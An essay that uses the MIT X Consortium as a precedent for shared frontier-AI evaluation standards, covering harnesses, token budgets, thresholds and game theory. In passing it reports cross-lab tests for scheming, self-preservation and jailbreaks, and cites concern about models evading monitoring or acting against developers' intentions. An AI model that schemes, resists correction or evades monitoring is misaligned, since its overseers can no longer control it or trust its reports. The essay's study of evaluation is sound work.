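# The MIT X Consortium as a precedent for shared AI evaluation standards

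## The X Window System, its consortium and the parts of an AI evaluation

Competing computer makers used the MIT X Consortium to give the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) authority over the X Window System, or X, which they all sold. X is software for drawing windows on a computer screen, and from January 1988 the consortium's task was to keep it from breaking into incompatible versions. AI developers compete just as hard today, and each tests its own models for dangerous abilities. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed a neutral body with the same kind of authority over those tests, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. How useful the consortium is as a precedent depends on what the computer makers handed over and which parts of a test rivals could share.

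### How X works

A window system shares one screen among several programs. Each program draws in its own area and receives the keystrokes and mouse clicks meant for it. Dick Pountain explained in the computer magazine Byte (1989) that the window systems of 1980s personal computers, including the Macintosh's, depended closely on the hardware of a single machine. X divides the job between two programs, only one of which depends on the display hardware.

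The server runs on the machine in front of the user and controls its screen, keyboard and mouse. The client is the application, such as a text editor, and may run on the same machine or a distant one. Newcomers often find these names backwards because they expect the server to be the distant machine. Client and server communicate through the X protocol, a fixed set of messages in a fixed format.

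To draw a rectangle on the screen, a client calls a routine from Xlib, X's library of drawing functions. Xlib turns the call into a packet that holds a number for the type of request, the packet's length and the rectangle's coordinates. The server receives the packet over the network and draws the rectangle with whatever graphics hardware its machine has. If the user clicks inside the window, the server sends back a 32-byte packet describing the click. In Pountain's example, a person at a terminal in London runs a program on a Cray-2 supercomputer in Berkeley, California, over a satellite link. The program needs no code specific to the London terminal. A manufacturer that wanted X on a new machine had to rewrite only the layers of the server that deal with the operating system and the display.

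This works only while both sides use the same protocol. If one vendor changed a request's number or format, other vendors' clients would fail on its screens.

The X server can move, resize and stack windows, but a separate client, the window manager, determines where they go. Pountain described X's philosophy as providing the mechanism for drawing windows and leaving out the policy for using them.

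### From W to X11

X began as a rewrite of W, a window system from Brian Reid and Paul Asente at Stanford, according to Keith Packard's *A Political History of X* (2020). Bob Scheifler of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science announced X by email on 19 June 1984. David Rosenthal, who later worked on X at Sun Microsystems, reprints the email in *X Window System At 40* (DSHR's Blog, 2024). W was synchronous, so a program had to wait for a reply after each request. Scheifler made X asynchronous, so a program could keep sending requests without waiting, and he said it was about twice as fast as W. He recommended it as "a good starting point for experimentation" and admitted that it had no documentation.

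Project Athena, MIT's programme for computing in teaching, had to connect workstations from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), IBM and other makers. MIT would not buy a uniform set, and no single vendor seemed willing to donate one. According to *X Consortium Definition* (2005) by the Linux Information Project (LINFO), the obvious solution was a graphics system that did not depend on any one maker's machine.

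X spread beyond MIT with version 10. According to *The X Window System, Version 11* (Gettys, Karlton and McGregor, 1990), MIT released it in the autumn of 1985 and DEC shipped it as a product the following January. Three people had written the hardware-independent code in less than a year, and it had limits. X10 could not handle displays with more than 16 bits per pixel, and Rosenthal, who moved it to a Sun workstation, found that its keyboard support worked only with DEC's hardware. The vendors were still fairly content. In a talk that Jonathan Corbet reported in *LPC* (2009), Packard recalled that they thought the job was nearly done, and that the developers had to plead for one more "small" set of changes.

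The small set of changes became a complete redesign because the designers concluded at their first meeting that no protocol could both stay compatible with X10 and support the displays they foresaw. They also had to hurry, because each new application for X10 made an incompatible change harder. Work began in late spring 1986, with contributors from DEC, MIT and Sun. They circulated the design for public comment that summer, met face to face only three times and settled the rest by email. MIT released the result, X11, on 15 September 1987.

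The designers left three-dimensional graphics out of X11. Including them would have added at least a year to the work, and Gettys and his co-authors thought that the political controversy over how to design them might have prevented X11 from being finished. The designers instead allowed for *extensions*, which are optional additions to the X protocol that leave the core unchanged. A server without a given extension still works with every client that does not need it. Non-rectangular windows, which the designers had rejected for the core, later became an extension.

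MIT published X11 as a written specification together with working code. A *steward* is the body that others recognise as having authority over a shared standard and its official text or code; for X in 1987, that was MIT. A *reference implementation* is working code that the steward publishes to show how to meet the specification. The X Consortium called its code the sample implementation because the developers wanted later programmers to be able to build a server from the protocol document alone. Their release notes, *X Window System, Version 11, Release 1*, called that document the "definitive description" of the core system and warned that the sample server was not necessarily meant as a reference implementation. By the definition above, the sample server was still a reference implementation, but it ranked below the text. The ranking mattered because the two did not always match. The builder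 of an independent X server recalls, in TUHS's *X and NeWS history (long)*, significant differences between the sample server and the written standard.

### The founding of the consortium

X's success left MIT in an awkward position. Tech Monitor wrote some years later that a research project could suddenly attract serious money from industry, but also needed support that academic research had not required. MIT decided to give up stewardship of X, but nine major computer vendors objected when it met them in June 1987, while X11 was still in testing. According to LINFO, the vendors insisted on a neutral party because X would otherwise split into several incompatible versions, as Unix had.

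Workstation vendors relied on Unix, but most sold a proprietary variant, and Packard complains of the many gratuitous differences among them. A *fork* is a separate version of shared code, or of a standard, that someone develops outside the steward's control. *Fragmentation* occurs when versions differ so much that products no longer work together or, where the standard is a test, that nobody can compare the results. Forks do not always lead to fragmentation. Packard recalled in his 2009 talk that every vendor made its own closed fork of the X code, yet a client could still draw on any of their servers as long as each fork kept to the protocol. In June 1987 the vendors were asking for protection against fragmentation, and the arrangement that followed still allowed them to fork.

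LINFO wrote its account of the meeting eighteen years later and cites no source. Gettys and his co-authors refer readers to *X Window System*, a book by Scheifler and Gettys that contains a history written closer to the events. The consortium's description of itself fits the vendors' argument. In *XConsortium(1X)*, a manual page that came with a later release of X11, the consortium's staff defined MIT's role as "vendor-neutral architectural and administrative leadership" for an industry that needed to cooperate on common interfaces.

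The consortium opened in January 1988 inside the Laboratory for Computer Science, with Scheifler as director and membership dues as its income. That same month, more than a thousand people came to a conference on X at MIT. *X Conference Trip Report* (Peterson, 1988) lists the fourteen members that Scheifler named there: Apollo, Apple, AT&T, Bull, Calcomp, DEC, Fujitsu, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Sequent, Sony, Sun, Tektronix and Xerox. Some of them had their own window systems. Sun was developing NeWS, and Apollo had been shipping a system since 1981. Apollo engineer Joe Bowbeer gave a talk at the conference, preserved in InfiniteMIT's *Project Athena*, on how X could share a screen with Apollo's system. The company did not want to take the old system away from customers who had spent seven years writing code for it.

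The members kept their own products but gave MIT final authority over what counted as X. The manual page described the director as the "ultimate architect" for all X specifications and software, and the consortium issued the official standards. *FYI on the X Window System* (Scheifler, 1991) listed nine of these as of January 1991, including the protocol, Xlib and the extension for non-rectangular windows. Two more specifications remained drafts until someone could show working implementations.

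Two of the people closest to X later judged the consortium harshly. Gettys (2001) wrote that X stopped thriving on the day the consortium was formed. He blamed the vendors' constant fights and the conditions they attached to their support, and thought the arrangement had subverted the open culture in which X had grown up. Packard said in 2009 that all innovation on X stopped once the consortium took over maintenance of the code. Both men spoke with hindsight and as supporters of open development, and Gettys allowed that there may have been no choice. Their complaint was about progress, and Packard judged X favourably on compatibility, which the vendors had asked for in 1987. After 25 years, he said, X could still run applications that were 20 years old.

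Stewardship of X passed from MIT to an independent company, X Consortium, Inc. According to the company's own history, *XConsortium*, it received all of MIT's rights on 1 January 1994. Stewardship then passed in 1997 to The Open Group, an industry body; in 1999 to X.Org, which The Open Group had set up; and in 2004 to the X.Org Foundation, which software developers lead.

### The four layers of an AI evaluation

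An AI *evaluation* measures what a model can do or how it behaves, and the term includes tests for dangerous capabilities. X had a protocol at the bottom with a library and various conventions above it, and the consortium could set a standard for each. An evaluation also has layers: the risk and its threshold, the test items, the procedure, and the report. A consortium of AI labs might agree on all four or only on some. A test of skill at cyberattacks, with invented numbers, shows what each layer contains.

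The risk is the harm that the developer worries about. Here it might be that a person with little training uses the model to break into a company's network, which would otherwise take an expert. The *threshold* is the test result at which the developer says it will add safeguards or hold the model back. If the developer sets it at half of the tasks, that choice is a judgement about how much danger is acceptable, which measurement can't determine.

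The *test items* are the individual questions or tasks. This test has forty, each a small simulated network with a known weakness and a secret file, and the model solves an item when it retrieves the file's contents. Items can become less useful in two ways. *Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, which lets the model reproduce a solution it could not have worked out. *Saturation* is the point at which top models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. If every new model solves 39 or 40 of the networks, the developer learns very little from running the test again.

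The procedure has two parts, the harness and elicitation. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a *harness*, the software that presents the test items, gives the model tools, and records and scores its answers. In the cyberattack test, the harness describes the network to the model, runs the model's commands on an isolated machine, and returns the output. It repeats this until the model produces the secret or reaches a limit. *Elicitation* is the testers' effort to get the model's best performance through better prompts, more tools, retries and more computing power.

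Elicitation can decide the result. Suppose that the model has a one in ten chance of solving any given item on a single attempt, and that attempts are independent. With one attempt per item, it will solve about four of the forty, or 10 per cent, which is far below the threshold. With ten attempts, its chance of solving an item at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, so it will solve about 26, which is above the threshold. A threshold of "half of the tasks" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the number of attempts.

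The report is what the developer tells others. For this test, a useful report would identify the exact model version, the items, the harness, the number of attempts and the computing budget, and would state the score with its uncertainty. With only forty items, a score of 65 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way, if the items are a fair sample of the tasks that matter. That range reaches down to the threshold, so a reader who sees only "above the threshold" would not know how close the result was.

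The vocabulary of X applies to most parts of an AI evaluation. The written procedure corresponds to the protocol document, and a harness published by the consortium would be its reference implementation. A lab that altered the harness for its own use would be creating a fork. If enough labs did this in different ways, the standard would fragment and their scores would no longer be comparable. The test items have no good counterpart in X, because publishing them can make them less useful, which was not true of the X protocol.

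An evaluation also differs from a *conformance test*, which checks whether a product follows a specification. Peterson reported in January 1988 that a separate X Testing Consortium was developing a suite of validation tests for X. An AI consortium could run conformance tests on its members' harnesses, such as checking that each one counts attempts in the agreed way. But an evaluation score is a finding about the model, and the specification cannot determine in advance what it should be. A model that fails all forty tasks has followed the procedure just as well as one that solves them all.

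The split between mechanism and policy in X suggests one way to divide the layers. The consortium could fix the procedure and the form of the report, which are mechanism, and leave thresholds to each developer or to governments. Two labs could then agree that a model scored 65 per cent and still disagree about whether to release it. A similar choice caused problems for X. It did not prescribe how programs should look, and Sun backed one style of interface, Open Look, while Hewlett-Packard and DEC backed another, Motif. Both camps built on the same core protocol, but Packard describes the outcome as a fragmented market and confused application developers.

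## How evaluations of the same model come to differ

AI evaluation is already fragmented in the way the computer makers feared X would be. Developers and outside testers publish many results, but readers often cannot compare them, even when the testers used the same items. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no broad safety protocol that testers applied consistently across the leading models. Organisations chose their own threat models, limits on attempts, graders and reporting formats. Differences in procedure are the best-measured reason that results differ, because researchers can change only the harness and keep the model and items the same.

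### One set of questions, three harnesses

Starace (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, putting the same questions to five models through three harnesses (also called scaffolds). The questions came from GAIA, a set of 466 tasks that require a general-purpose assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. GAIA's own software scored the answers, so no human or AI grader had to make a judgement. Each model tried each question three times with each harness. The harder of the experiment's two levels had 86 questions, which makes 258 runs per model and harness at that level.

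ReAct, the simplest harness, has the model take an action, look at the result and decide what to do next. The planner-actor-rater harness divides the work into three roles: a planner breaks the task down, an actor carries out the pieces with tools, and a rater reviews the answer and can ask for more work. In the planner-executor harness, the model writes a complete plan without any tools and then starts afresh with the plan in hand. These are the scores of the flagship models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the harder level:

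| Harness | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7, counting failed runs as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 76.4% | 69.4% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Planner-actor-rater | 77.9% | 75.2% | 83.7% | 69.8% |
| Planner-executor | 82.2% | 86.0% | 82.4% | 65.5% |

Excluding the last column, each company's model ranks first once. Switching the harness changed Opus's score by 28 points. The largest gap between models under the same harness was 21 points, with ReAct. The three models were within 9 points of each other under one of the other harnesses and within 4 points under the other.

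Some of the gain for Opus may have come from the tools, because ReAct supplied a web browser while the other harnesses supplied a search tool and a text editor. But the planner-actor-rater and planner-executor harnesses had identical tools, and Gemini still scored 11 points higher with planner-executor. The order of the models is less certain, because with only 86 questions each score has a margin of error of roughly 7 or 8 points either way, and the three models' ranges overlap under both of these harnesses. Starace also left the models' reasoning modes off, so the scores probably understate what they can do.

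The last column exists because of a software fault. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error that the test software could not read, and the run stopped. This happened in 43 of Opus's 258 runs with planner-actor-rater and in 53 with planner-executor. Opus leads under planner-actor-rater if the tester leaves those runs out, but comes last under every harness if the tester counts them as wrong answers. Unless a written procedure specifies how to treat failed runs, testers who follow it could rank Opus differently.

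Other researchers have also found that the harness has large effects, though not on every test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems in open-source software for a model to fix. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the harness changed scores on it by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models through more than one harness. The ranking changed substantially with the harness on most of the leaderboard's tests, but largely held on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

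Some evidence points the other way. Starace cites Ndzomga's study of 33 harnesses, in which the ranking of models stayed stable even though their scores became harder to predict. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared its default harnesses with two coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5. Neither product seemed to do better than the default harnesses with the same model.

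Gundlach and colleagues found that the same harness can help one model a great deal, do little for another and make a third worse. Readers therefore can't correct for a harness by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

### Attempts and token budgets

Elicitation can matter just as much. Models read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and testers usually cap the number a model may use on each task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the effect of raising the cap in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It ran six models on five tests with one ReAct-style harness, allowing between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens and up to 999 answers per task. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half the harness only acknowledged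 the answer. Allowing models to submit again raised scores on every test. Feedback helped most on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields.

Whether a test should give feedback depends on the danger being tested. A hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, but someone trying to make a pathogen may wait weeks for a result and may never get a clear one. Two labs could each make a sensible choice about feedback and end up with scores that can't be compared.

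The cap on tokens matters most for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an "80 per cent time horizon" for cyberattacks, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The leading models' horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the lower cap, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the increase from 2 to 14 hours, or 2.8 doublings, is equivalent to about 13 months of progress. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, however, because the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, according to AISI.

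The cap also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. A government that relied on the lower cap would underestimate both the current danger and how fast it is growing.

A low token cap can make a safety test understate what a model can do. Longer tasks need more tokens, so the cap cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A lab that stopped at 2.5 million could truthfully report that its model had failed, without knowing whether the model could carry out the attack. A higher cap does not help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's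 score levelled off within the usual budget.

### Smaller differences

Even a multiple-choice test can be run in different ways. Everyone who runs GPQA-Diamond uses the same 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers. But Epoch AI compared four widely used software packages for running it and found that their instructions were worded differently. Their default settings for temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the instructions and the temperature for one OpenAI model, its average score ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, a difference that chance could explain with so few questions.

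The connection to the model can distort scores more. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on one test differed by 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the standard one. Several companies may host the same open model, and they do not all run it correctly. Epoch AI found that one host never received the reasoning effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Other hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and a tester who scores those responses as failures is partly measuring the host.

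Testers do not always run the same items either. OpenAI once used 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because it had trouble getting the others to run, while Epoch AI uses 484. Epoch AI also made major changes to its harness in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*, so its earlier and later results come from different procedures. Items may also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, some because their tests reject correct solutions.

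Readers could allow for some of these differences if reports stated their uncertainty, but many do not. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Rivals and governments as testers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of its models' usual safeguards for the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. It found that o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse.

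OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for hallucination, scheming, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) and obedience to the right instructions when instructions conflict. In the hallucination tests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made more mistakes. Which company's models did better depends on how the scorer treats a refusal. A doctor might prefer models that decline more often, but someone brainstorming might not.

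OpenAI cautioned that the comparison was not exact, since each company had different access to the two sets of models and knew its own much better. The companies had exchanged models without agreeing on a procedure, so they ended up with two sets of results, each from tests that one of the competitors had designed.

Government institutes have tried giving several testers the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with a pilot in November 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, languages and hallucination. They concluded that seemingly small differences in method could affect the results. In a second exercise, which covered ten languages, the disagreement was often between an AI grader and a person who spoke the language, so the institutes still needed human reviewers. In a third, in 2025,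 they tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks, and focused on problems of method rather than ranking the models. The source of a disagreement was easier to find in these exercises than in the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, because the testers had planned the work together.

### Three thresholds for one danger

Developers also test for different things. In 2025, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a different threshold for help with biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "High" threshold at meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and also to deploy them. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety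 Framework, a model met the threshold if its help to people with low or medium resources would add to the expected harm on a severe scale.

The three definitions overlap, but they could give different answers for the same model. A model that helped a novice grow a pathogen but not spread it might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's definition also requires a judgement about how likely an attack is and how many people it would hurt.

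The companies' reports differed too. In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind then reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level, which lies below the threshold. Readers could tell that all three companies were concerned, but they could not tell which model gave the most help.

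### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure that needs no harness. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. As a first step, he published the company's own figures on 22 November, although they gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

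Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to guess the next token in a vast body of text. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Perplexity is e^L, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options.

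Measuring a pretrained model's loss on text outside its training data would avoid many of the problems above. The tester needs only the model and the text, so nobody has to agree on tools or retries. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

But two labs' figures may still not be comparable. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. A standard could solve this by having labs divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. The labs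 would still have to agree on the text, and a lab whose training data resembled it would have an advantage.

Pachocki also wanted to use the measure to slow development when necessary. Labs would adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

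The most serious problem with using loss as a measure is that it does not cover reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting rewards for good results. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

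OpenAI's own data support him. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss on OpenAI's graph, though they were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from work done after pretraining.

Kaplan's other objections concern how labs would respond to a limit. Labs could change their training in ways that made the loss look worse without making the model weaker, and lose almost nothing by doing so. Or they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

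These are strong arguments against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had not proposed one. Kaplan would keep loss and also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The harder problem is finding common measures for those three.

Kaplan's capability scores illustrate the difficulty. They come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score is an S-shaped function of a × (C − D), so it is near the bottom when the benchmark is much too hard for the model and near the top when the benchmark is much too easy. Because the method fits all these numbers together, it can compare models that were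 tested on different benchmarks.

According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the research group, Anthropic made its own version of Epoch's index by adding hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. This doesn't undermine Kaplan's argument, because all of his scores come from the same version. But another lab could not place its own models on Anthropic's scale without Anthropic's private tests.

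### Which differences a standard should remove

Some evaluations differ because testers want to know different things. Epoch AI suggests a standard harness for comparing models, and a leading product such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers of three open-source projects to review code that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected many changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer are both worth measuring. A standard should make clear which one a score refers to, and it could leave room for both. It should also make clear which threshold a developer uses, and it could allow different ones, since thresholds reflect how much risk each developer will accept.

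Other differences serve no useful purpose. One tester runs 477 problems and another 484, or one counts a failed run as wrong and another leaves it out. These resemble the gratuitous differences among Unix variants that Packard complained about. A steward could settle them without preventing any lab from asking the questions it cares about.

Token budgets and harnesses are harder to classify because labs have good reasons to choose their own, but the choice can decide the result. McFadyen and colleagues recommend a fairly simple solution for budgets, which is to report how the score changes as the model uses more tokens and to compare models at matched budgets. If one lab stops at 5 million tokens and another at 50 million, readers can still compare the results up to 5 million, provided the rest of the procedure is the same. Harnesses have no such common range, so labs that want to keep their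 own would also have to run a shared one. On tasks that take tens of millions of tokens, that means paying for an expensive test twice.

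## Why competitors adopt or abandon a common standard

A lab will pay to run a shared test only if it gets enough in return. The computer makers in the X Consortium faced a similar choice, since adopting a common window system meant giving up a way to stand out. Economists study such choices with small games, in which a company's payoff depends on its rival's choice as well as its own. The games suggest that once companies have settled on a shared window system, they will more or less keep to it without enforcement. Labs can't be relied on to keep to a shared safety test unless they would lose a lot by leaving it.

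### Network effects and the window-system game

A product has *network effects* when it becomes more useful as more people use it or something compatible with it. The effect is direct for telephones, because each new subscriber is one more person to call. It was mostly indirect for X. A workstation that ran X could display any program written for X, so each new program made the workstation more attractive, and each workstation sold gave programmers another reason to write for X. A company that abandoned X would lose access to those programs.

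Suppose two workstation makers must choose between window systems A and B. The first has already invested in A and the second in B. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell gives the first maker's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second maker adopts A | Second maker adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| **First maker adopts A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First maker adopts B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both adopt A, the second maker would slightly prefer that both had chosen B, but switching to B alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. The first maker is in the same position if both adopt B. Nobody has to enforce either outcome, because no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. Economists call such an outcome a *Nash equilibrium*.

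The zeros in the table are too low, since a maker that goes its own way still sells some machines. *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019) splits the payoff into two parts. A company gets a private benefit b if it uses the technology it prefers, perhaps because it owns the patents or has a head start. It gets a coordination benefit c if both companies use the same technology. With b = 1 and c = 2, the 3s and 2s in the table stay the same, but two makers that each stick to their own system now get 1 apiece. For a maker that preferred the other system, leaving a settled standard still lowers its payoff from 2 to 1. It would gain by leaving only if b were larger than c.

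The hard part is settling on one technology in the first place. In one equilibrium of this game, each company chooses at random and picks its own technology with probability (b + c)/2c, which is 3/4 here. The two companies then choose the same technology only 3/8 of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 1.5. Either would have done better by accepting the other's technology at once, for a payoff of 2. As b rises towards c, the chance of agreement falls towards zero.

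When companies disagree over a standard, they can quickly lose sales because buyers hold back. In 1997, makers of faster modems split between two incompatible standards, X2 and K56Flex. Simcoe and Watson report that sales were slow and that no major internet provider adopted either one. Both camps then accepted a compromise from the International Telecommunication Union, which reached consensus in February 1998, much sooner than the two years it had forecast. Modem sales were strong after the union approved the standard.

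### Committees, markets and the Unix camps

*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways companies can settle on a standard. In a committee, companies negotiate before any of them makes an irreversible choice. In a market, one company commits itself without discussion and hopes the others will follow.

The market fails to produce a common standard when two companies commit to different technologies at the same moment. Suppose each of two companies has a one in two chance of committing in any given month. Half of the time, exactly one commits and the other follows. A quarter of the time, both commit and end up with different standards. The other quarter of the time, both wait and face the same odds next month. Overall, they reach a common standard two times in three. In a committee, two companies that both insist on their own technology can meet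 again. They are more likely to agree in the end than they are in the market, but they lose little by insisting, so the talks can drag on.

Farrell and Saloner concluded that companies coordinate more often when they negotiate in a committee than when individual companies commit themselves and try to lead. They found that the committee is slower but does better overall, even after allowing for the value of speed. A mixture of the two, in which companies negotiate but any of them may also commit itself and try to lead, works better still.

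X seems to have become a common standard through a mix of early adoption and central authority. DEC was already selling X before the consortium opened, so the members had a system to start from, although Sun would have preferred its own, NeWS. The consortium's director at MIT had the power to settle disputes and knew the technology well. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, found that a neutral party with the power to break deadlocks can improve on both a long stand-off and an immediate random choice, even if it doesn't know which proposal is better.

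AT&T, Sun, DEC, Hewlett-Packard and IBM were all founding members of the X Consortium, but they failed to agree on Unix at about the same time. In 1987 AT&T, which owned the original Unix, announced a large investment in Sun, and Sun was to base its future versions of Unix on AT&T's. According to Simcoe and Watson, Sun's competitors feared that this would seriously disadvantage them. In 1988, DEC, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and others formed the Open Software Foundation to develop their own Unix, and AT&T and Sun responded with a rival group, Unix International.

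Axelrod, Mitchell and colleagues (1995), in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances*, tried to explain who joined which Unix camp. They assumed that a company wants its alliance to be large but dislikes having rivals in it, especially close ones. The value of an alliance to a company is then

U = S − αD − (α + β)C

where S is the combined size of the other members, D is the combined size of the distant rivals among them and C is that of the close rivals. The weight α measures how much the company dislikes allying with any rival, and β is the extra dislike for a close one. If α is 0.5 and β is 1, a distant rival of size 10 adds 5 to the value of the alliance, while a close rival of the same size takes away 5.

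Nine companies can divide into two camps in 256 ways. Axelrod and his co-authors used a formula to look for divisions in which no company would want to switch sides, and found two. One of them matched the real camps for every company except IBM, which it put on the same side as AT&T and Sun. That is a good fit, but it comes from a single episode, and the formula could not predict which of the two divisions would occur.

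Close rivals such as Sun and Apollo nevertheless sat together in the X Consortium. I think the difference in ownership explains much of this.

No member had a stake in X comparable to AT&T's in Unix. MIT sold no computers and published the code for all the members, so a company that accepted X did not give a competitor a head start (in Simcoe and Watson's terms, b was small).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also close rivals, and if one of them owned a shared test, the others would be in the position of AT&T's licensees. Anthropic's capability index, for example, depends on tests that only Anthropic has. A test from a neutral steward would avoid that problem, but the labs would still have a reason to abandon it.

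### The evaluation game

Standards bodies usually have no power to enforce their standards. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) write in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that these bodies rely instead on persuasion and network effects. A safety test has very weak network effects. If a lab tests its model in its own way, the model still answers questions and writes code just as well, and no customer's software stops working. A strict test can also delay a release or require the lab to add costly safeguards.

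Suppose two labs have agreed on a strict common test, and each could switch to a more lenient test of its own. The payoffs are again invented.

| | Second lab keeps the common test | Second lab uses its own lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| **First lab keeps the common test** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First lab uses its own lenient test** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second lab keeps the common test, the first can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by leaving, because it releases sooner and its results look better. If the second lab leaves, the first still does better by leaving, since it gets 2 instead of 1. The same is true for the second lab, so both leave and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by keeping the test. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same process, in which one company cuts its safety testing to launch sooner, its competitors feel pressure to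 match it, and all of them invest less in safety than they would like while their positions in the race hardly change.

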